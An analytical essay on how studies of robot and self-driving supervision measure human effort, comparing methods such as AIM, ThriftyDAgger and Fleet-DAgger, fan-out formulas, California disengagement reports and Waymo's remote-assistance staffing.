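Calls can become rarer only if the agent's new situations score lower than its old ones. Cai and colleagues argue that calls become rarer because the scores fall as the agent improves, but β is a percentile, so it falls along with the scores. If all the scores dropped equally, the agent would still call in about 5% of situations like those in its records. On a simplified test road, calls did become rarer. After 2,000 steps the agent called only near some traffic cones and a roadblock, after 3,000 it no longer called at the roadblock, and by 4,000 it did not call at all.

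AIM also needs some expert actions to start from, so the expert watches the agent's first two drives and steps in as a human-gated supervisor would.

### One experiment, three measures

The 2,000-step limit in Cai and colleagues' experiment applied to what they call *expert-involved steps*. Every training step counts as one in a human-gated method, but only the expert's own actions count in an agent-gated method. The results are averages over five runs.

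In MetaDrive, the agent had to reach its destination through heavy traffic without crashing. EnsembleDAgger, like ThriftyDAgger, is an agent-gated method whose trigger uses the agent's uncertainty.

| MetaDrive | Who decides | Expert actions | All steps | Expert-involved steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | expert | 900 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 61% |
| PVP | expert | 400 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 62% |
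| EnsembleDAgger | agent | 2,000 | 3,600 | 2,000 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | agent | 2,000 | 9,500 | 2,000 | 58% |
| AIM | agent | 1,900 | 7,700 | 1,900 | 82% |

The expert succeeded in 84% of drives, only slightly more often than AIM's agent. In their abstract, Cai and colleagues claim a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. In this table, the success rate improves by about 40%, but the two methods use nearly the same number of expert actions.

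The other task was MiniGrid, a simple grid world where the agent has to open a series of doors to reach a goal. The expert succeeded 78% of the time.

| MiniGrid | Who decides | Expert actions | All steps | Expert-involved steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | expert | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| PVP | expert | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 34% |
| EnsembleDAgger | agent | 2,000 | 5,600 | 2,000 | 38% |
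| ThriftyDAgger | agent | 2,000 | 7,400 | 2,000 | 42% |
| AIM | agent | 400 | 4,400 | 400 | 63% |

How AIM's cost compares with PVP's depends on what the evaluator counts:

| AIM's cost relative to PVP's | MetaDrive | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| By expert actions | 4.8 times | 2 times |
| By expert-involved steps | about the same | one-fifth |
| By all steps, if someone watches AIM too | 3.9 times | 2.2 times |

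In MetaDrive, AIM requires more of the expert by two of these measures, but its agent also receives more expert actions to learn from. Cai and colleagues trained new agents on the expert actions that each method had collected. For the same number of actions, the agents trained on AIM's data and on PVP's succeeded about equally often, so an expert action was worth roughly the same for training in both methods.

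PVP's expert acted on 19% of the steps she watched. At that rate, she would have had to watch 10,000 steps to supply the 1,900 actions that AIM's expert supplied. Even if an expert had watched all 7,700 of AIM's steps, AIM would have used slightly less expert time per action than PVP. But most of AIM's advantage comes from assuming that nobody watches between calls.

### Does the saving hold for a human supervisor?

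In the extended formula, PVP's expert in MetaDrive spent 1,600 steps watching (W) and 400 acting (D). Those 2,000 steps include any time she needed to take over. AIM's expert spent 1,900 steps acting, and Cai and colleagues set her watching and switching time to zero. On these figures, AIM took about 100 fewer steps of expert time.

Peng and colleagues' participants completed 37,000 steps in about an hour in the same simulator, roughly ten steps a second. At that pace, AIM's advantage over PVP is ten seconds. If each switch took 2.72 seconds, the average for a driving takeover, two interventions (four switches) would use up that advantage.

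At the same pace, a person probably couldn't look away between calls. AIM's 7,700 steps would last about twelve and a half minutes. The published tables give the number of expert actions but not of calls. If each call lasted ten seconds, there would have been 19, with about half a minute of driving in between. A supervisor can't do much else in half a minute, so in practice she would watch for all 7,700 steps.

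AIM's advantage is more likely to hold in MiniGrid, because nothing in a grid world moves while the agent waits for an answer. AIM also saved 1,600 expert-involved steps there. If its 400 expert actions came in 100 calls, with two switches each, AIM would keep its advantage as long as a switch took less time than eight watched steps.

The first two drives are a warm-up, and Cai and colleagues' count for the agent-gated methods leaves out the warm-up steps on which the expert only watched. If each drive lasted 300 steps, including them could add as many as 600 steps to a budget of 2,000. Every method had the same warm-up, so it doesn't favour AIM over ThriftyDAgger.

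The comparison may also be unfair to PVP. To test the triggers alone, Cai and colleagues trained every agent only by imitating the expert's actions, but PVP was designed to learn from the steps where the expert did not act as well. When Peng and colleagues stopped it from spreading values to those steps, its success rate in their experiment fell from 86% to 22%. The full method might therefore have learned more from 2,000 watched steps than the 62% indicates.

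A larger doubt is whether the simulated expert, a neural network trained on 20 million steps of driving, is a good substitute for a person. HG-DAgger reached 61% success with 900 of the network's actions, but only 5% in Peng and colleagues' study, where a person supplied 39,000 actions. The two studies may have differed in other ways, and the human result may come from a single run. Still, people react late, act inconsistently and get tired, which probably makes them harder to imitate.

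Whether anyone can stop watching also depends on how much harm a missed call can do. A crash in MetaDrive harms nobody, but Peng and colleagues object to agent-gated training for real cars because the safety of the people inside would depend on an unpredictable agent. Saunders and colleagues hold that an algorithm which decides when to ask for oversight must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, so it has to either block the action itself or make sure that a person is watching. AIM does not guarantee this, so in a car like Kelly and colleagues' the safety driver would have to stay, and W would be as long as the drive.

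Saunders and colleagues suggest an arrangement that takes less of a person's time when the task can wait. The algorithm blocks any action that might lead to an unfamiliar situation and sends it to a person, who judges it when she has time. She doesn't have to watch the agent, but she still has to understand each case before judging it.

### Newer methods and their measures

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) tested an agent-gated method on a real robot arm with a human operator. A ready-made model estimates from camera images how much of the task the robot has completed. The robot calls the operator when this estimate stops rising or drops sharply, as it does when the robot loses its grip on an object. The success rate rose over two rounds of corrections in all four real-robot tasks, for example from 65% to 80% for stacking blocks.

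Li and colleagues measure the burden with a score called *return on human effort*. It is the success rate of the robot and the human together, divided by one plus the share of attempts in which the human takes over. A team that always succeeds but needs help every time scores 0.5, the same as a robot that never calls for help and fails half the time.

The score does not include time. In this study the operator kept control until the end of the attempt, so an early call required more active time than a late one, but both counted as one takeover. The score also leaves out any watching. In the real-robot tests, a person judged whether the situation was still recoverable each time the robot called, and that work does not count as human effort.

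Li and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger reacts only after something has gone wrong, and that the robot may repeat failed grasps for several seconds before it requests help. They consider this a limit on its use in high-risk settings. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives more of the supervisor's work to a second software agent, which decides when to intervene, chooses the correction and returns control. A human can still take over as a safety backstop. If that person has to be able to step in within a second or two, she still has to watch the whole run, even if she never intervenes.

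## How much time did people spend when it was measured?

The comparisons so far mostly counted steps or actions, and many used a program as the expert. In the user study for ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues timed ten people as they supervised simulated robots. Each participant tried one human-gated method and three agent-gated ones.

### How ThriftyDAgger decides when to call

ThriftyDAgger's trigger combines novelty with the risk of failure. It measures novelty as the variance among the actions that five neural networks output, each trained on a different random sample of the supervisor's actions.

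A separate network, Q, estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task if it takes action a in situation s. The *risk* is then

risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

In training, a step that reaches the goal gets a target value of 1. Any other step gets 0.9999 times the network's estimate for the next step, so a success raises the estimates for the steps that led to it. The estimates can be rough because the network only has to separate risky situations from the rest.

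With SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, someone has to choose the thresholds by hand. With ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor sets a budget, α, for the share of steps on which the robot may call for help. The robot then sets the novelty threshold so that a share α of the situations it has visited lie above it, and sets the risk threshold the same way. With a budget of 1% and 5,000 visited situations, the 50 most novel and the 50 riskiest would lie above the thresholds. Because either threshold can trigger a call, the total can reach twice the budget. In a simulated test with a 1% budget, novelty triggered calls on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, or nearly 2% together.

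The budget limits how often the robot calls the supervisor, but not how long each intervention lasts. The robot takes back control only when its action is close to the supervisor's and the risk is below the median for the situations it has visited. As in LazyDAgger, this strict rule makes interventions longer.

### Three robots and a card game

Each participant supervised three simulated robot arms, which had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The robots had learned the task from 30 demonstrations. The participants were 18 to 37 years old, and some knew nothing about robotics or AI. They tried each of the four methods for 350 time steps, in random order. At every step, each robot working on its own took one action, and so did the participant if she was controlling a robot.

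With the agent-gated methods, participants played Concentration, a game of turning over face-down cards to find matching pairs. When a chime sounded, they switched to the robots' screen, helped each waiting robot in turn, and then returned to the cards. Hoque and colleagues chose the game to imitate tasks that need continual focus, such as writing a research paper.

Participants using HG-DAgger, the human-gated method, did not play a card game. Hoque and colleagues show on their project page that these participants saw all three robots at once, could enlarge the view of any one, and chose when to take control.

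| Average per session | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Task successes | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | no game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Steps each robot waited for help | not reported | 38 | 37 | 26 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and participants found 58% more pairs. Compared with HG-DAgger, ThriftyDAgger needed 25% fewer interventions but only 9% fewer human actions.

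The larger saving came from the steps on which participants did not act. ThriftyDAgger left them free for about 171 of the 350 steps. With HG-DAgger, they did not act on about 152 steps but had to watch during all of them, so they had no free steps.

### The same sessions in seconds

Hoque and colleagues also recorded how long each session lasted and how long the participant spent controlling a robot. Participants spent the rest of the session watching the robots when using HG-DAgger, but had that time free with the other methods.

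| Average in seconds | Controlling a robot | Watching | Free | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 533 | 260 | 0 | 793 |
| SafeDAgger | 448 | 0 | 165 | 613 |
| LazyDAgger | 415 | 0 | 194 | 610 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 365 | 0 | 260 | 626 |

Participants happened to spend 260 seconds away from the controls with both HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger, but they were watching robots with HG-DAgger and playing cards with ThriftyDAgger. Measuring only active time would not distinguish the two.

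The size of ThriftyDAgger's advantage over HG-DAgger depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions | 198 | 179 | 9% |
| Interventions | 10.6 | 7.9 | 25% |
| Time controlling a robot | 533 s | 365 s | 31% |
| Expert time | 793 s | 365 s | 54% |
| Expert time per task success | 155 s | 40 s | 74% |

Part of the reduction in seconds comes from the software. HG-DAgger's sessions lasted longer because the computer took longer to draw all three robots at once. If those sessions had been as short as ThriftyDAgger's, the reduction in expert time would have been 42%. The reduction is 49% when measured in steps, which don't depend on the computer's speed.

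SafeDAgger required twice as many interventions as HG-DAgger but 43% less expert time, so the number of interventions alone would wrongly suggest that it took more of the experts' time. However, its robots succeeded less often, so the expert time per success was about the same, at 149 seconds for SafeDAgger and 155 for HG-DAgger.

These figures for the agent-gated methods may leave out some switching time. SafeDAgger interrupted people almost three times as often as ThriftyDAgger, yet participants took about two seconds per action with both. Either they switched very quickly or the timer did not capture the switch. Quick switching is plausible, because participants sat at one computer and the simulator waited for their first key press.

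ThriftyDAgger's 7.9 interventions involved up to 16 switches. If each switch took 2.72 seconds, the average for a driving takeover, expert time would rise to 408 seconds, still about half of HG-DAgger's. At 16 seconds per switch, the expert would have no free time left.

### What the card game adds

Measuring how long a supervisor is free does not show whether she can use the time. The card game gives some evidence on this, because a player has to remember where the cards are and an interruption can make her forget.

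| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time per intervention | 7 s | 19 s | 33 s |
| Card pairs per free minute | 6.4 | 6.5 | 7.6 |

Participants had 58% more free time with ThriftyDAgger than with SafeDAgger, but found 86% more pairs. Fewer interruptions may have made each free minute more useful, though the evidence is mixed. With LazyDAgger, participants were interrupted less than half as often as with SafeDAgger but found pairs no faster.

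If the differences in speed came only from the time needed to get back into the game, we could estimate that time from the scores. Comparing ThriftyDAgger with SafeDAgger gives 1.4 seconds per intervention, while comparing it with LazyDAgger gives almost six. The scores vary too much between participants to tell which estimate is more accurate.

After the sessions, participants rated each method for mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5. HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger scored significantly worse than the other two, which scored about the same. Participants found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots with HG-DAgger. With SafeDAgger, they often made little progress in the card game and felt that the robots kept asking for help in very similar situations.

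Neither the number of interventions nor expert time predicts both of these results. LazyDAgger was less frustrating than HG-DAgger, although it had almost as many interventions. SafeDAgger was frustrating even though it took much less expert time than HG-DAgger, probably because the free time came in pieces of seven seconds.

### How far the result can be trusted

With ten participants, the difference in task successes is much more certain than the difference in human actions. The average numbers of successes, 5.1 and 9.2, are about two standard deviations apart, while the average numbers of actions, 198 and 179, are only about half a standard deviation apart, so the 9% saving in actions could be due to chance.

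Free time under HG-DAgger was zero because Hoque and colleagues told participants to watch continuously and gave them nothing else to do. If participants had also had the card game, they might have found some pairs while glancing at the robots, probably with fewer task successes. Although the study shows how much attention ThriftyDAgger freed, it doesn't show how much HG-DAgger needed.

The comparison also favoured agent-gated methods in general, because participants could safely ignore the robots until the chime. A missed call could waste a robot's attempt but not hurt anyone. The researchers were testing their own method on a single simulated task, and one of them ran the sessions. They also chose LazyDAgger's thresholds by hand, and different thresholds could have changed how often it called people and how long each call lasted.

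### The saving in actions did not carry over to training

In separate experiments, Hoque and colleagues had a human expert train one robot at a time. The figures below exclude the initial demonstrations.

| Task | Measure | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring on peg (simulated, 10,000 steps) | Interventions | 124 | 84 |
| | Human actions | 1,705 | 4,153 |
| | Success without help | 57% | 73% |
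| Stacking blocks (simulated, 10,000 steps) | Interventions | 201 | 153 |
| | Human actions | 2,858 | 4,196 |
| | Success without help | 56% | 52% |
| Routing a cable (real robot, 1,500 steps) | Interventions | 31 | 27 |
| | Human actions | 301 | 347 |
| | Success without help | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

ThriftyDAgger required fewer interventions than HG-DAgger in all three tasks but more human actions. In the ring task, it took 32% fewer interventions and 2.4 times as many actions. Leaving out watching time, its burden would be lower only if the two switches in an intervention together took longer than 61 actions, or about two minutes at the pace of the user study. Its advantage therefore comes entirely from not requiring the expert to watch, since HG-DAgger's expert had to attend to all 10,000 steps and ThriftyDAgger's to 4,153 plus the switches.

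The length of the interventions may explain why ThriftyDAgger required fewer human actions than HG-DAgger in the user study but not in training. Each action in the user study moved the robot twice as far, so an intervention should have needed about half as many. The average number of actions per intervention fell from 49 to 23 with ThriftyDAgger but rose from 14 to 19 with HG-DAgger. With HG-DAgger, the participants apparently kept control much longer than the expert had, perhaps because they were less skilled or less sure when to give control back. An experienced supervisor might have needed fewer actions with HG-DAgger than with ThriftyDAgger in the user study too.

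Hoque and colleagues also tested the trained robots with a human available to help. On the ring task, both methods succeeded in all 20 attempts, but ThriftyDAgger needed more interventions (27 against 23) and more human actions (426 against 342). On the cable task, both succeeded in all 15 attempts with six interventions each, but ThriftyDAgger needed 44% fewer human actions (23 against 41).

### A second task in every condition

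*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) partly fills the gap left by the missing card game. Twenty people supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each person completed three ten-minute missions, one in which the robot never called for help and two with different kinds of alert. In all three, including the one without alerts, they also had to check objects that the robot had detected.

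One kind of alert followed fixed rules and sounded when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. The other came from a network trained on earlier missions, mostly to recognise when a human intervention would lead to more exploration. These alerts were most frequent when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help. ThriftyDAgger uses only the first condition, so it may request help even when the supervisor can do little.

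| Average per mission | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Alerts that led to a useful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants reported the highest workload when they had no alerts and had to notice problems themselves. This supports the finding that watching is tiring, this time with people supervising a real robot while doing a second task throughout. Participants said the alerts reduced the need for constant monitoring and helped most when they were busy checking objects.

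The learned alerts reduced the number of calls by 37%. Total recovery time per mission, calculated as the number of alerts times the average recovery time, fell from roughly four minutes to two. However, the reduction in average recovery time was not quite statistically significant. Recovery time also includes the robot's own progress after the person has helped, so it is a better measure of lost robot time than of expert time.

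Jiang and colleagues measured exploration, workload and trust, but not how well people did the object checking. Their results therefore don't show how much attention the alerts freed for other work, which the card pairs did show. Most of their participants were also novices. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot, and the timing of their interventions differed with their expertise. The saving may therefore differ for experienced operators.

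### Operator time on real robots

*Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reported operator time in seconds for a robot that learns partly on its own. Many tasks are easier to undo than to do, so a person demonstrates the easy direction, such as pulling a disk off a rod, and the software reverses the recording to teach the robot to put the disk on. The robot then practises both directions in turn, so it usually resets the scene itself. When a reset fails, practice pauses until an operator restores the scene.

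The researchers compared this with a person demonstrating the hard direction 50 times. The middle column below adds the robot's practice time, as if the operator had to stay and watch.

| Seconds of operator time | Reversal method | Reversal method, if someone watches | Hard demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 997 | 3,469 | 2,077 |
| Mouse | 1,251 | 3,160 | 2,734 |
| Test tube | 1,022 | 2,387 | 1,957 |
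| Brush | 971 | 2,001 | 3,141 |
| All four | 4,241 | 11,017 | 9,909 |

The reversal method reduced operator time by 57% overall and produced robots that succeeded more often. But if a laboratory required someone to watch the robot practise, the method would take 11% more operator time than the hard demonstrations, even though the operator's other work would be the same.

The resets also show that a count can be a poor measure of time. The robot failed to reset the disk in 20% of cycles and the mouse in 5%, but the operator spent a total of 21 seconds on recovery for the disk and 45 for the mouse. If each of the 60 practice episodes ended in one reset, the disk reset failed about 12 times, and each failure took less than two seconds to fix. That is hardly enough time to walk over to the robot, so the recorded time probably excludes switching time.

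*HIL-UMI* (2026) instead measures how much collection time each recorded frame takes. On a real robot, HG-DAgger needed 413 milliseconds per frame, compared with 73 for HIL-UMI. At those rates, collecting 10,000 frames would take about 69 minutes with HG-DAgger and 12 with HIL-UMI. Unlike a count of frames, this measure can show the time spent waiting for useful data.

Long stretches of human control are not always useful, though. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people watched simulated robots learn and corrected them over about 2,000 runs. Using fully trained robots as a reference, the researchers found that the human's action was better than the learning robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the task and the person. Two systems can therefore take the same amount of active time but get different amounts of useful teaching from it.

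### Recent work still relies on partial measures

Much of the research from 2026 still reports only part of the supervisor's time. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-gated methods that used the same number of expert actions and found that the timing of a takeover affects how much the robot learns. Keeping the number of actions equal makes it fairer to compare learning, but one method could still interrupt the expert far more often than another.

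In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator supervised all 1,009 episodes in which real robots collected new data. The operator and robot together completed 98% of them. The researchers measured the operator's burden as the share of frames under human control, which generally fell as the robots learned. Unlike a count of interventions, this share reflects how long they lasted, but it excludes the time the operator spent watching the robots act on their own.

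*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trained 96 robots together, also used HG-DAgger with human operators monitoring the robots. Its software learns from a stretch of actions, typically one second long, only if a human supplied all of them. The researchers designed this filter to reduce the influence of hesitation and abrupt movements around a takeover. So the time a person needs to get oriented can reduce the amount of usable training data as well as take up expert time.

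Longer free periods are easier to use for real work. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot on a production line that needed an operator mainly to load and remove material, about every 12 to 15 minutes. In between, the operator ran electrical checks on finished parts. ThriftyDAgger's participants had about half a minute between calls, which was enough to turn over some cards but would rarely be enough to finish an inspection.

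## How many agents can one person supervise?

A supervisor who is free between calls can do other work, as the operator on the production line does, or supervise more agents. Researchers in human-robot interaction have studied the second option for more than twenty years, mostly by measuring time. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defined the basic measures.

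### Neglect time and fan-out

*Neglect time* (NT) is how long an agent can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Someone has to choose that level. For a robot crossing a field, it might be a minimum speed towards the goal. *Interaction effort* (IE) is roughly the time the supervisor needs to get the agent working well again. It covers choosing which agent to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction, so it includes both active time and the time spent switching into the situation.

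*Robot attention demand*, RAD, is the share of the supervisor's time that one agent takes up:

RAD = IE / (IE + NT)

Her *free time* is the rest, 1 − RAD. *Fan-out*, FO, is the number of such agents that she can operate at once:

FO = 1 / RAD = (IE + NT) / IE

Suppose two agents each need help six times an hour, one for a minute at a time and the other for five minutes.

| | One-minute calls | Five-minute calls |
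|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour | 6 | 6 |
| Interaction effort | 1 min | 5 min |
| Neglect time | 9 min | 5 min |
| Attention demand | 10% | 50% |
| Free time | 90% | 50% |
| Fan-out | 10 | 2 |

Both kinds of agent need the same number of interventions, but a company with 100 agents would need at least 10 supervisors on duty if the calls are short and 50 if they are long. If the supervisor needed another half-minute to understand each situation, fan-out (the number of agents one person can supervise) would fall from 10 to 7 for the agent with short calls, but only from 2 to 1.9 for the agent with long calls.

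If someone must watch an agent the whole time, its neglect time is zero and its fan-out is 1, no matter how rarely that person intervenes. The formula assumes that a supervisor attends to one agent at a time, unlike the HG-DAgger participants who watched three robots at once.

Neglect time can be misleading on its own. A robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the supervisor can neglect it for longer even though it gets less done. Supervisors who don't trust a robot also tend to step in before they have to, which shortens the neglect time researchers observe in real use.

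Interaction effort is harder to measure because most of it is thinking, and an observer can't see exactly when someone starts thinking about a robot. Olsen and Goodrich suggest calculating it from fan-out. The experimenter gives a person more robots than she can handle and regularly counts how many are performing acceptably. The average count is an estimate of fan-out, and the formula gives IE = NT / (FO − 1). If the neglect time is nine minutes and an average of seven robots are performing acceptably, interaction effort is 1.5 minutes. Another way to estimate fan-out is to add robots until the team's performance stops improving, but this takes many trials.

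Interaction effort also grows with the number of robots. The supervisor has to find the one that most needs help and remember more about what each was doing, so a fan-out calculated from her work with one robot is probably too high. Software can choose the robot for her, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that it may keep sending her to a robot with a broken wheel that she should abandon. She may also take longer to understand the situation if she doesn't know why the software chose a robot.

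### When agents have to wait

To supervise ten agents with one-minute calls, the supervisor would have to be busy every minute, with each call arriving just as the last one ended. In practice, two agents will sometimes need help at the same time and one will have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time, WT, to the formula:

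FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

IT is interaction time, which plays the same role as interaction effort. Waiting time is the time an agent waits while the supervisor helps another, plus the time before she notices that it needs help. If both are zero, the result matches Olsen and Goodrich's.

The size of the correction depends on how many agents there are. Suppose the agents with one-minute calls need help at random moments and the length of the calls also varies randomly. A standard queueing model then gives these figures for one supervisor who notices every call at once:

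| Agents | Average wait per call | Supervisor busy | Fan-out with waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 s | 39% | 7.6 |
| 6 | 43 s | 56% | 6.2 |
| 8 | 75 s | 71% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 121 s | 83% | 4.0 |

With ten agents, each call waits two minutes for one minute of help, and the corrected fan-out is only four. If the supervisor had four agents, calls would wait much less and the same formula would give almost eight. The formula's result matches the number of agents supervised at about six, so six is the most sensible estimate here. An evaluator who reports a corrected fan-out should therefore also report how many agents the person was supervising when the waits were measured.

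Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, eight agents would be enough to reach that level.

In the experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones that had to reach and attack targets on schedule. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of the four versions of the planning software. The simplest version showed a table of times, while the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

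Drones spent an average of 35 seconds waiting for an operator who was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds waiting because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Including these waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could control by 36% with the most automated software and by up to 67% with other versions.

One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and the queues grew. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that the small groups make the differences between versions uncertain.

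Most of the waiting came from problems that nobody had noticed, so an agent that calls for help could in principle remove much of it. If a call is missed, the agent still has to wait until the supervisor happens to look.

The experiment did not measure switching latency separately. The software recorded when an operator selected a drone and when she gave it a solution, an average of 82 seconds later, but not when she had understood the situation. Cummings, Pina and Donmez separately reviewed their laboratory's experiments in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*. They found that they had neglected to measure how operators divided their attention and had tended to choose popular measures that were easy to collect.

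### Return on Human Effort

When several people supervise a large fleet, someone or something has to decide which robot gets help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues, in *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), studied this problem for robots that learn from the help they receive. They proposed a measure called *Return on Human Effort*, or ROHE:

ROHE = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total helping time)

M is the number of supervisors and N is the number of robots. In the experiments, the reward was 1 for each completed task. Helping time is the total time all supervisors spent controlling or resetting robots, in hundreds of time steps. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero if nobody helps. The final score is the expected value over many runs. The Reward-DAgger study by Li and colleagues also uses a metric called *return on human effort*, but theirs counts takeovers instead of time.

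Suppose 100 robots complete 1,000 tasks, and ten supervisors spend a total of 20,000 steps helping them. The score is 10/100 × 1,000/201, or about 0.5. If the robots had completed the same tasks with half as much help, the score would have been almost twice as high, whether the supervisors gave that help in many short interventions or a few long ones.

The formula counts the time supervisors spend helping but not the time they spend on call. If the ten supervisors were each on duty for 10,000 steps, only 20,000 of their 100,000 steps count. Adding ten idle supervisors would double M and raise the score from 0.5 to 1.0, even though the company would be paying twice as many people for the same total amount of help. This doesn't affect comparisons between methods that use the same number of robots and supervisors, like those by Hoque and colleagues. To compare different staffing levels, an evaluator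 could divide the number of completed tasks by the supervisors' total hours on duty.

Fleet-DAgger gives each robot a priority score at every step and sends any free supervisor to the robot with the highest score. The version that Hoque and colleagues propose puts stuck robots first, followed by those with high uncertainty about their next action and those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, this version leaves stuck robots idle so that supervisors can teach the others.

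In the main experiment, ten programs acted as supervisors for 100 simulated robots over 10,000 steps. The robots had to walk on two legs, walk on four legs or turn a cube in one hand. The proposed method completed more tasks than the alternatives in all three settings, and its ROHE was up to 8.8 times as high. In a test with four real robot arms and two human supervisors, it was only slightly better. One reason may be that people choose freely between equally good actions, so a robot that learns from them can be uncertain which to take even when it doesn't need help.

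Hoque and colleagues assume that supervisors understand each robot's situation perfectly and can move between robots without delay. The shortest intervention in the simulation lasted five steps. If switching robots also took five steps, a supervisor who gave only the shortest interventions would spend half her working time switching. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of which robot to help matters a great deal, but it does not show that one person can supervise ten robots, a ratio the researchers set in advance.

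### What California's disengagement reports counted

Self-driving cars are the largest public example of people supervising fleets of agents. During tests, a safety driver often sits in the car, ready to take over. For years, companies testing in California had to report their *disengagements*, which people often used to judge how much human help the cars needed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains that the old rules required a report of any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. A driver taking over as a precaution near roadworks therefore counted the same as one taking over because the software had failed.

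A count of disengagements leaves out the hours a safety driver spends watching. Suppose a test car averages 20 miles an hour and goes 10,000 miles between disengagements. Its driver spends 500 hours in the car for each one. If another car travels at the same speed but disengages every 1,000 miles, its driver also spends 500 hours in the car over 10,000 miles but reports ten disengagements. The first car may well drive better, but it hasn't saved any of the safety driver's time. The company saves that time only when it can take the driver out of the car.

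California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies no longer have to report every disengagement, only takeovers in which the driver was responding to a system failure that stopped the software from driving reliably. The department made the change because companies were reporting too many routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety.

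The new reports should be more useful for judging safety, but they are an even weaker guide to human effort, since they leave out routine takeovers as well as watching. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* lists other data companies now have to report that could help, including miles travelled and vehicle immobilisations. For cars with a safety driver, dividing the miles by the average speed would give a rough estimate of the driver's hours. Immobilisations can show where a car needed help that didn't come quickly enough.

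### Seventy people on duty for 3,000 cars

When the safety driver leaves the car, some of the work moves to people in remote-assistance centres. They answer queries from the car's software or suggest a path, while the software usually keeps driving. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often this happened. None would disclose it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, answered only that the frequency varies.

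In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, reported that as of 17 February it had about 70 remote-assistance workers on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars for each worker on duty. The cars provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week.

This ratio differs from the fan-out, partly because many of the cars are parked or charging at any moment. If cars average 20 miles an hour while driving, four million miles a week takes 200,000 hours, so about 1,200 cars are moving at an average moment. That is about 17 for each person on duty.

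We can still use the figures to calculate the most attention the cars could be getting. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. At 20 miles an hour, the cars drive for about half an hour per ride, including empty travel. If each person helps one car at a time, the average car has someone's attention for at most 6% of its driving time, so remote staff can't be driving the cars most of the time.

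The figures don't show how far below that limit the real number is, because time on duty includes time spent waiting for requests. Suppose each request takes 20 seconds of staff time. At the same staffing ratio, staff who are busy half the time handle about 2.6 requests per ride, while staff who are busy 5% of the time handle about one request for every four rides.

Waymo has the data to answer this question. In its letter to Markey, the company wrote that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, and judges remote staff partly by how long they take to handle a request. It declined to release the number of requests or its operator-to-vehicle ratios, which it considers confidential. It also argued that the raw number of requests is not material to judging the software's performance, because the car resolves the vast majority before a person answers.

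That is a reasonable objection to using the count to measure the car's ability. But for measuring human time, a request still matters if someone had already started to look at the situation when the car withdrew its question, because it took up her time even though she gave no answer. Waymo reports that its cars receive advice within "a matter of seconds" on average, so each withdrawn request would probably take little time, but there could be many of them.

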